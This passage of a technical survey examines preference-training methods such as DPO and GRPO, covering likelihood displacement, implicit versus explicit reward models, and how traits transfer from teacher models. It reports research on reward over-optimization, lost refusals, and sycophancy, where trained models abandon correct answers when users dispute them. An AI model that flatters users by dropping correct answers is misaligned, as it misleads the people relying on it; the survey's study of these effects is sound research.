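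This reversal did not occur under the hinge loss. Probability moved from the top ten tokens to less likely ones, which made the output more random. The late stage under DPO and IPO resembles the squeezing effect, while the shift under the hinge loss is closer to the opposite. Where the lost probability goes therefore seems to depend on the loss as well as the model.

These results are correlations. Likelihood changes along with the number of training steps, the regularization strength and the distance from the reference model, and any of these could be harming the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured that distance as divergence from the reference model and found over-optimization with DPO, IPO and SLiC in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

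### Displacement that helps

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSFO*, deliberately encouraged displacement so that models would rely on documents supplied with a question instead of facts remembered from pretraining. The model answers each question twice, once with the document and once without. The answer based on the document becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one. A few hundred such pairs are enough for training with DPO.

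Both responses lost probability, but the models became more faithful to the documents. To see where the probability went, Tang and colleagues used MemoTrap, a test in which models must give familiar sayings unfamiliar endings. In one prompt, the model must end the quote "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right" instead of the usual "yourself". After training, the requested word was more probable and the usual word less probable. The two changes had a correlation of −0.58. If the two words had only exchanged probability, the correlation would have been −1, so the probabilities of other words must have changed too, although the paper describes them as essentially unchanged.

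Strengthening the push against the rejected response by up to half raised the MemoTrap score from 76.2% to 78.3%. Tang and colleagues attribute this gain to additional displacement. The stronger push also increases the overall training signal, so the experiment doesn't isolate displacement as the cause.

The contrast with the refusal experiment suggests when displacement is safe. In SSFO, the chosen response is the model's own imperfect answer, which mixes the document with remembered facts, so probability can move to better answers. Each SSFO pair also differs in exactly the behavior training is meant to change. In most of the refusal pairs, the two responses agreed on whether to refuse and differed only in wording. The direction from the rejected to the chosen response therefore carried little information about whether to refuse, and nothing in the loss kept the probability on refusals.

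### Evidence from larger models

Razin and colleagues' evidence for catastrophic displacement, including the refusal result, comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. The fall in the probability of chosen responses is better documented at larger scales. Pang and colleagues measured it in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, an older model from 2023. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 added a likelihood term to their preference losses, partly to prevent this fall. The developers evidently considered it a risk worth addressing, but their choice doesn't show how much harm it would have done.

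A stronger model wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. If a model refuses unsafe requests more reliably, developers who sample pairs of responses from it in the same way will get two refusals more often, and those are the pairs that caused the problem. The experiments on small models can't establish whether a much larger model would also lose its refusals.

### Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards

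Displacement also occurs without fixed preference pairs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use to train reasoning. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response gets a weight

A = (r − μ) / s

where r is its reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of responses with positive weights and lowers that of responses with negative ones. If six of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the other two earn 0, each correct response has a weight of 0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. The push against an incorrect response is then three times as strong as the push towards a correct one.

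Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single update changes the likelihood of correct responses. They used mathematics problems and three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and reset each model before every question. In the DeepSeek model, the correct responses to a sizeable share of the questions became less likely, and in the two Qwen models, many became barely more likely. The researchers call both the losses and the small gains lazy likelihood displacement.

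The questions with the smallest gains often had incorrect responses that were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. This fits the finding that similar responses cause displacement. It also shows that the problem persists even when the incorrect responses are sampled from the current model.

When the researchers removed the penalty on incorrect responses, the probability of correct ones usually rose much more. But the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model performed 1.3% worse on average than it did with ordinary GRPO. As with DPO, making the good responses in the training data more likely didn't by itself produce a better model.

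The consequences were more serious for models that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions in several steps, with searches in between. In the run they describe in detail, the likelihood of correct responses first stagnated and then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120. The reward kept rising during this period, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

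Single-update tests on up to 50 questions showed the same acceleration. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses lost likelihood on more than half of the questions. Part of the reason is that, by step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, so it penalized these good searches along with the wrong answers that followed.

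The researchers regard the falling likelihood as the core mechanism of the collapse. As evidence, they show that penalizing such falls stabilized training and improved benchmark results over plain GRPO by 45% for the 3B model and 37% for the 7B model. But the penalty also limits how much the model can change overall, which could stabilize training for other reasons.

The model's entropy also rose sharply before the collapse. Correct responses in GRPO are samples from the current model, and the average log-probability of a model's own samples is the negative of its entropy. Falling likelihood and rising entropy are therefore largely the same observation, and both could result from an instability that began elsewhere. Earlier explanations include a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

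## How well learned preferences rank responses unlike the training data

Likelihood displacement changes what a model writes, but it need not harm the model's ranking of responses, because a ranking depends only on differences between scores. Researchers have studied ranking on unfamiliar responses mainly by comparing implicit and explicit reward models. The two types can share the same initial language model, training pairs and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit model uses w · h, and an implicit one uses β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. When everything else is the same, a difference in accuracy shows the effect of computing the margin from log-probabilities.

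### A small gap on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison. They trained both types from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. Two further tests each changed one thing. The first used UltraFeedback's prompts with new responses from Llama 3 models, and the second replaced the Reddit posts in the TL;DR summarization data with news articles.

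Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit model was 3% less accurate than the explicit one on average and 7% less accurate at most. The table averages the nine combinations of model and training dataset:

| Test pairs | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

The two types of reward model were equally accurate on data like their training data, and both lost more than ten points of accuracy on other datasets. Most of that drop therefore does not depend on the type of model.

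The implicit model sometimes scored higher, depending on the training dataset. After training on Arena, the implicit version of Gemma-2B scored 60.1% on RewardBench and the explicit one 56.3%, largely because of the reasoning questions. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit version scored higher, with 69.4% compared to 63.8%.

Lin and colleagues also compared the two types of model under different training recipes, each chosen because it gave that type its best validation accuracy on UltraFeedback. They trained the explicit models for one epoch and the implicit ones for two, at a lower learning rate.

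### Ranking without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can rank responses correctly without being able to write correct ones. This counts against one proposed explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit reward model has a harder task. Its reward for a response rises only if it becomes more likely to write that response, and writing a correct solution is often harder than checking one.

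The proof starts from the reference model, multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. Every correct response then has a reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, a total of 10⁻³⁰ grows to at most 2.2 × 10⁻²⁶, so the model would still almost never write a correct response.

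The factor can also be so large that the limit no longer rules anything out. With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a margin of 1 gives a factor of about 10⁴³. The argument still holds because a correct ranking needs only a positive margin, so a much smaller δ is enough.

They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every vertex of a graph exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large graph. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that doesn't. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs and tested it on 200 new ones:

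| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, training graphs | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking accuracy, test graphs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model ranked responses slightly better than the explicit one, but it wrote no correct cycle when the researchers sampled one response for each of the 1,200 graphs. That result rules out a success rate above about 0.25%, but not a lower one. A random ordering of ten vertices follows the cycle built into the graph only about once in 181,000 tries, so the model could have done much better than chance and still written no correct cycle.

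Small changes in probability are enough to rank the orderings. Suppose training makes every valid step 20% more likely than under the reference model and leaves invalid steps unchanged. A correct ordering has nine steps between its ten vertices, so its probability rises by a factor of 5.2. The probability of an ordering with one invalid step rises by a factor of only 4.3, so it ranks lower. However, a correct ordering that began with a probability of one in a million would still have a probability of only about five in a million, so the model would rarely generate it.

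Razin and colleagues add that the difficulty of generation may still explain why DPO and RLHF produce models of different quality, even though it doesn't explain why implicit reward models rank less accurately.

### How one pair changes the score of an unseen response

Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on the particular tokens in a response. To show this, they calculate how one training step on a pair changes the reward of an unseen response. They keep the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer, which is the vector w for an explicit model and the matrix of token unembeddings for an implicit one. With a bar marking the unseen response, the explicit reward changes by

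Δr = ηg · [h̄ · (h⁺ − h⁻)]

Here η is the learning rate and g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the gradient weight of the training pair. The unseen response's reward rises if its representation aligns more with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The tokens affect this change only through their representations, so if the pretrained model represents "certainly" much like "yes", a step that raises the reward for "yes" also raises it for "certainly".

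For an implicit model, the change is approximately

Δr ≈ ηgβ² · [Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ⁺ (h̄ₖ · hₗ⁺) − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ⁻ (h̄ₖ · hₗ⁻)]

The sums run over every token k of the unseen response and every token l of the chosen or rejected one. The coefficients ρ are the same inner products of prediction errors that appear in the theory behind the CHES score. For a token a in the unseen response and a token b in the training response, the coefficient is

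ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − π(a in b's context) − π(b in a's context) + Σ_z π(z in a's context) · π(z in b's context)

It is always positive if the tokens are the same. If they differ, it is likely to be negative when each token would also be probable in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1 in both the training context and a new one, and the hidden embeddings of the two contexts have an inner product of 1. Training prefers "yes" to "no". Leaving out the common factor, the rewards in the new context change as follows:

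| Token | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.42 | −0.18 | +0.60 |
| "sure" | −0.48 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| "no" | −0.18 | 1.22 | −1.40 |

"Sure" means the same as "yes" here but loses reward, because the two tokens compete for probability. An explicit reward model would raise the reward of "sure" if it represented "sure" more like "yes" than like "no".

### Tokens that never appeared in training

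A theorem shows how sharp this difference can be. It assumes that hidden representations are fixed, that training responses are one token long, and that both types of model can order the training pairs perfectly. Each test pair consists of two tokens that never appeared as training responses. Under gradient descent, both types reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%.

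The proof relies on the softmax normalization cancelling in the margin for one-token responses, so each training pair changes only the unembeddings of its own two tokens. Two unseen tokens keep their original unembeddings, so their reward margin remains zero, a tie that Razin and colleagues count as half correct. This doesn't conflict with Im and Li's guarantee for DPO, which covers new prompts with the same response tokens.

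The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to the explicit model, so w approaches the maximum-margin direction. After enough steps, the model correctly orders every test pair that this direction orders correctly. That could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on how the pretrained network represents the responses.

The exact tie results from the assumptions. When the whole network is trained, the hidden embeddings also change, which can shift the order of unseen tokens in either direction.

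### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

The first experiment trained all the parameters of four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked the models whether they agreed with statements from Anthropic's persona collection. The researchers wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained the models to prefer agreement, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

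Both the explicit and implicit models ranked all the original responses correctly. The explicit models also ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly, while the implicit models got only about 2% of them right. The theory fits the explicit models' results well. The maximum-margin direction, computed from the models' representations before training, correctly ordered all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the base models.

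An accuracy of 2% is far worse than the 50% in the theorem, so the implicit models must have learned something that reversed the order. The wording may be partly responsible. Two of the four rejected responses in training began with "My", and so did both paraphrases that express agreement. A model that learned to make "My" less likely as the first word would tend to misorder the test pairs. Such a model would be relying on a superficial cue, as Razin and colleagues argue, but the size of the effect could be specific to these few sentences.

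Their larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average ranking accuracy:

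| Test pairs | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Maths training: explicit | Maths training: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
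| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the implicit models were less accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording but not less robust to changes of domain. They leave open why implicit models sometimes do better in a new domain.

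The chat results support the first half of this conclusion less firmly than they seem to, because the implicit models were already 10.6 points behind the explicit ones on the original UltraFeedback test pairs. Paraphrasing lowered both types' scores by about 6.6 points, while translation lowered the explicit models' scores by about 10 points and the implicit models' by only 3. The researchers attribute the initial gap to wording as well, since the test responses express familiar kinds of content in new words. The maths training gives a cleaner comparison because both types scored 97% on RewardMATH. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models then scored 98.8% and the implicit ones only 51.5%. However, this contrast comes from a single dataset, on which the implicit models did better after chat training.

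The initial gap is also much larger than in the earlier study, where the explicit models led by at most 2.7 points on UltraFeedback. This may be because Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples for one or two epochs, while Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five. With more data, an implicit model is more likely to be trained on different wordings of the same meaning.

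Further tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ruled out two other explanations. The pattern remained when the explicit model averaged the representations at all positions in the response, and when the implicit model left out the reference model. A third type of scorer, built on the same six models, prompts the language model to say whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After maths training, it scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. Token probabilities can therefore work as rewards, and the problem seems to arise when the reward is the probability of the response's own tokens, although this third type was also trained with a different loss.

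### Whether a larger margin goes with better ranking

None of these experiments varied the training margin to see how it affects accuracy under shift, and Lin and colleagues report no margins. The closest evidence comes from the matched training losses in the second study. After chat training, both types had an average loss below 0.04, and a loss of 0.04 on a single pair corresponds to a reward margin of about 3.2. Both types fitted the training pairs with wide margins, yet their accuracies on RewardBench's mathematics pairs differed by 22 points.

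Razin and colleagues measured margins on the test pairs by dividing the absolute difference between the two rewards by the standard deviation of all rewards in the test set. On the new domains after chat training, the explicit models had a larger average margin than the implicit models (0.81 against 0.73) but lower accuracy (62.1% against 72.0%). Both types had their smallest margins on code, where they were also most accurate. The absolute difference is the same whichever response scores higher, so a large margin doesn't mean the model ranked the pair correctly.

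Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, compare margins across training datasets. They trained explicit reward models on frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all of them on the same UltraFeedback pairs:

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
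|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Among the three datasets that differ from the test data, accuracy was lower when the margin was larger. UltraFeedback had the largest margin and the highest accuracy, but it had the advantage of matching the test data.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores of the test responses. It is low if two scorers can give nearly the same margins on all the training pairs but very different scores to the test responses. For example, suppose the responses in every training pair differ only in the first of two features. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then give identical training margins, but they can rank a pair differently if its responses differ in the second feature. Even wide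 margins on the training data are no evidence of which vector is right.

The paper's theorem bounds accuracy using connectivity and margin, where margin means the gap in the true score that the model tries to learn. A large true gap helps because a moderate estimation error can't reverse it. The learned margins in the table are only a proxy for these gaps. PKU-SafeRLHF has lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy, so connectivity doesn't fully explain the order of the results either.

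Developers often sample N responses to a prompt and use the best as the chosen response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N widens the margins of the learned reward but reduces connectivity. If the rejected response is an independent sample, the margin between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 50th is about 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8. But the average chosen response rises from the 67th percentile to the 89th, so the data contain fewer comparisons between middling responses.

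### Reward models under shift in 2026

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on a weaker model's preference labels can look successful on the training distribution while failing on other preference datasets. Its evidence suggests that fine-tuning pulls the model's representations towards features of the training domain. Penalizing drift from the pretrained representations improved transfer and kept accuracy on the training distribution competitive. Such drift matters particularly for explicit reward models, because their advantage under changes of wording depends on well-organized representations.

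*RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 reward models on 1,097 cases covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. It covers diverse preferences, whereas most benchmarks are designed as if everyone preferred the same response. The best model ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the best of several responses in 49.3% of cases. Reward models that output a single number tended to combine accuracy with consistency under paraphrasing better than models that generate a judgement. The benchmark compares finished models, so it can't separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the training data.

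*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares generative and conventional value models, which estimate during reinforcement learning how much reward a response will eventually earn. The generative model was more accurate, and its advantage grew with distance from the training data, reaching a more than 50% reduction in squared error on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. This doesn't contradict the benchmark result, because value models don't rank finished responses.

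All these tests use fixed collections of responses, unlike reinforcement learning. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study attempts to remove a bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward model. They prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution, including ranking accuracy, can show whether the fix worked or moved the bias to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none reported with the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened the responses of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

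## What preference-trained models generate on new prompts

A model scores supplied responses in a ranking test but writes its own when in use. The DPO loss does not depend on how the model divides probability among responses outside the training pairs, and it includes no probabilities for prompts outside the training set. The model's responses to new prompts depend on how the change learned from the training pairs carries over through shared parameters.

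Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, illustrate this with three possible responses, A, B and C, that share two features. Each response's logit is the product of its features and a weight vector, which starts at (1, 1). Suppose the data contain only A and B, and judges prefer B. Training then moves the weights along the difference between the two feature vectors, (−½, ½). Two units of this difference take the weights to (0, 2):

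| Response | Features | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| B (chosen) | (½, ½) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| C (not in the data) | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both responses in the data lose probability, and C gains it because C lies further along the direction from A to B. This displacement improves the model if C is the best of the three responses and makes it worse if C is harmful, but the training loss is the same in both cases.

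### The coverage argument of 2024

Theorists have used such cases to show that DPO and RLHF can reach different solutions from the same data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. It proves that every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO has other solutions, some of which favour responses absent from the data.

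This can happen with just three responses, A, B and C. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of zero, and A is preferred to B in the only training pair. A model that gives A 0.1, B zero and C 0.9 has the lowest possible DPO loss, because it gives B no probability. RLHF rules this model out, because its penalty for diverging from the reference model is infinite when C has any probability. But PPO has a related weakness, because a reward model trained on narrow data can give unfamiliar responses scores that are too high.

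Song and colleagues object that earlier counterexamples rely on unanimous judges and arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. In their counterexample, DPO's implicit reward has a small mean squared error, ε, on responses that the reference model writes. They construct a model that gives A and B their optimal probabilities multiplied by e^(−√ε/β) and gives the rest to C. With β = 0.1, C gets 9.5% of the probability when the root-mean-square error √ε is 0.01, and 63% when it is 0.1.

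DPO provably comes close to the optimum under a condition called global coverage, which requires a constant K such that no model under consideration makes any response more than K times as likely as the reference model does. DPO's shortfall is then at most of the order of K√ε. RLHF needs this condition to hold only for models within a limited divergence from the reference, because it computes its penalty on responses that the current model writes.

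Language models give every response some probability, so the examples with exact zeros don't apply literally. But if the class of models is unrestricted, K must be at least 1 divided by the smallest probability that the reference model gives any response. Long responses have such small probabilities that K can easily exceed 10²⁹, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The constant for RLHF is smaller but can still grow exponentially with the divergence. The theorists also chose the bad models in the counterexamples by hand, so the counterexamples show that the loss permits such models but not whether gradient descent would reach them.

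### Two weak responses can improve a stronger model

In practice, the learned preference often generalizes well. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained models on pairs of the remaining weak responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after learning to imitate the chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs.

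Their main experiment used no judge. For each prompt, a small model wrote the chosen response and a still smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. The model in training was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed supervised fine-tuning. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
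|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | – | 63.0 |

Tülu was already better than both of its teachers in the runs with Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3B, and about equal to the stronger teacher in the run with Qwen 3B. The Qwen 3B run matched the results of training on the original Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o had picked the best responses from much larger models.

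Geng and colleagues tested how much the quality gap matters by building 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and having GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The benefit grew with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse, both with chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Training on these datasets made both the chosen and rejected responses less probable. The researchers suspect that this did harm because both responses were much better than Tülu's own, so training made good behaviour less likely.

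### Why the difference can teach more than either response

Geng and colleagues explain the gains with a theorem about logistic regression. Inputs x come from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the correct label is 1 if θ\* · x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A model is a vector θ, and its error rate is its angle to θ\* divided by 180°, so a model with 80% accuracy is 36° from θ\*. Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse one's.

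With a simple preference loss, the difference between the two log-probabilities, the average training step is proportional to

v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the two teachers' vectors, scaled to length 1. Write α_c, α_r and α₀ for the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with θ\*. The component of v along θ\* is α_c − α_r, which is positive however bad the better teacher is. Moving along v improves the student at first if

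(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ (e₀ · e_v)

Here e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's scaled vector and of v that are perpendicular to θ\*, and so represent errors. The right side is large only if the step reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. This rarely happens, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and random teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once d exceeds 2,000.

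However, if the errors of all three models are perpendicular to one another, even the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%. Training about twice as long cancels the gain, and training forever lowers accuracy to 57%, below both teachers. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of the error cancels in v, so the student can reach 87% and still has 85% after training forever. Teachers from one model family probably share many errors, which may partly explain why the Tülu recipe worked so well.

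The theorem can't describe likelihood displacement, because with only two labels, any probability one loses goes to the other. But it does show that a chosen response needn't be worth imitating. When chosen responses are worse than the model's own, raising their probability can hurt, as it did in the imitation runs, and lowering it is harmless if better responses become more likely. Lowering their probability does harm when they are better than the model's own. Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiment fits this view, since their chosen solutions were correct and adding a term that raised their probability improved accuracy.

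### Traits that come along with quality

Two teacher models differ in more than quality. About half of the preference pairs for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model follow the delta-learning recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disputed it. The rate was 12% before DPO and 32% after. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels gave 0.6%.

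The pairs contain almost no examples of this sycophancy. Only 11 have a user correcting a fact, and in those the user is typically asking for a legitimate update. Chosen responses endorsed the user's views no more often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it, so the signal seems to be spread across the dataset.

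The DPO formula explains how a trait can transfer without examples. If one model writes every chosen response, with probabilities p_c, and another every rejected one, with probabilities p_r, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward ln(p_c / p_r). Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal model gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [p_c(y | x) / p_r(y | x)]^(1/β)

Every response that the first teacher writes more often than the second gains weight, whether or not it is better. With β = 0.1, if the first teacher is twice as likely as the second to write a response, that response's weight is multiplied by about 1,000. A real training run makes only part of this change, and on new prompts it depends on the network to generalize the ratio between the teachers.

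Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate fairly well (R² = 0.76). Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the ratio also partly reflects the gap in capability. Six other preference losses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Training the student to imitate the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO, which is consistent with the difference between the teachers driving the effect.

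### When style enters the margin

Style can enter in the same way. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, split the reward margin of a log-linear model into two parts:

u = β(Δθ_c · ψ_c + Δθ_s · ψ_s)

The core features (c) determine which response is better, while the spurious features (s) only correlate with the verdict. ψ is again the feature difference between the two responses, and Δθ is the change in the weights since the start of training. A wide margin can come from either the core or the spurious features.

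Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that the first gradient step already gives weight to any spurious feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose judges care only about quality, but better responses tend to be longer. If the differences in quality and length have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the first step gives length about 80% as much weight as quality.

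They also argue that more data from the same source doesn't remove this reliance. That is true if length helps predict the verdict even once quality is known. But if verdicts follow a Bradley-Terry model that depends only on quality, and the model being trained represents quality exactly, DPO's optimum gives length no weight. Longer training would then remove the reliance learned in the first steps. The theorem's qualifier "generically" allows for this exception. These conditions are unlikely to hold for real datasets, because judges often favour length and models represent quality imperfectly.

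In an experiment with invented hotels, price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size only correlated with quality. A language model trained with DPO ordered 92% of pairs correctly when the correlation held, 74% when it disappeared and 64% when it was reversed. Adding randomly labeled pairs of equally good hotels that differed in the irrelevant details raised accuracy to 83% when the correlation disappeared and 87% when it was reversed.

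Style differences do more damage when the rejected responses are factually correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct new facts through further pretraining, then used DPO to help it recall them. The chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, 85% of the rejected answers were correct and differed from the reference only in features such as length and wording. DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, because making these answers less likely also made the model less likely to state the facts in them.

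The remedy swaps the chosen and rejected answers in pairs where the rejected answer is correct. The swapped pairs get a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is ⅔, and the net push on style is 2 − 3 · ⅔ = 0. This cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. With the remedy, accuracy on AToKE rose to 98.2%.

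The improvement may have causes other than cancelling style. Reversing a pair also makes the model's correct answer more likely, and an extra term in the loss keeps that answer from falling below its starting probability. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the method raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2%, while a DPO variant that corrects only for length reached 57.3%, so length seems to account for part of the problem. The AToKE results come from a single training run per method, although two other base models showed the same pattern.

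### Longer training and smaller β

Preference training can push a model too far in a useful direction. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1, and when both responses in each pair had three headings, the average stayed close to the original, at 6.1. The model had learned to add headings, but the pairs didn't indicate a limit.

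Yamamoto and Kawahara also found that too much training reduced accuracy. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, accuracy on QuALITY fell by about 6 points between the best checkpoint and the end of the single training epoch, both for DPO and for their own method. Halving the learning rate reduced the fall to between 1.2 and 1.4 points. They suggest that the decline depends on the product of learning rate and number of steps, so stopping early and taking smaller steps are largely interchangeable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* likewise found that quality often began to decline before the first epoch ended.

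A smaller β allows more of this movement. The gradient weight of a pair drops to 0.1 when its reward margin reaches 2.2. By then, the log-probability margin has grown by 22 if β = 0.1 and by 220 if β = 0.01. In the formula for two teachers, the exponent 1/β likewise means that a smaller β amplifies every difference between the teachers, including accidental ones.

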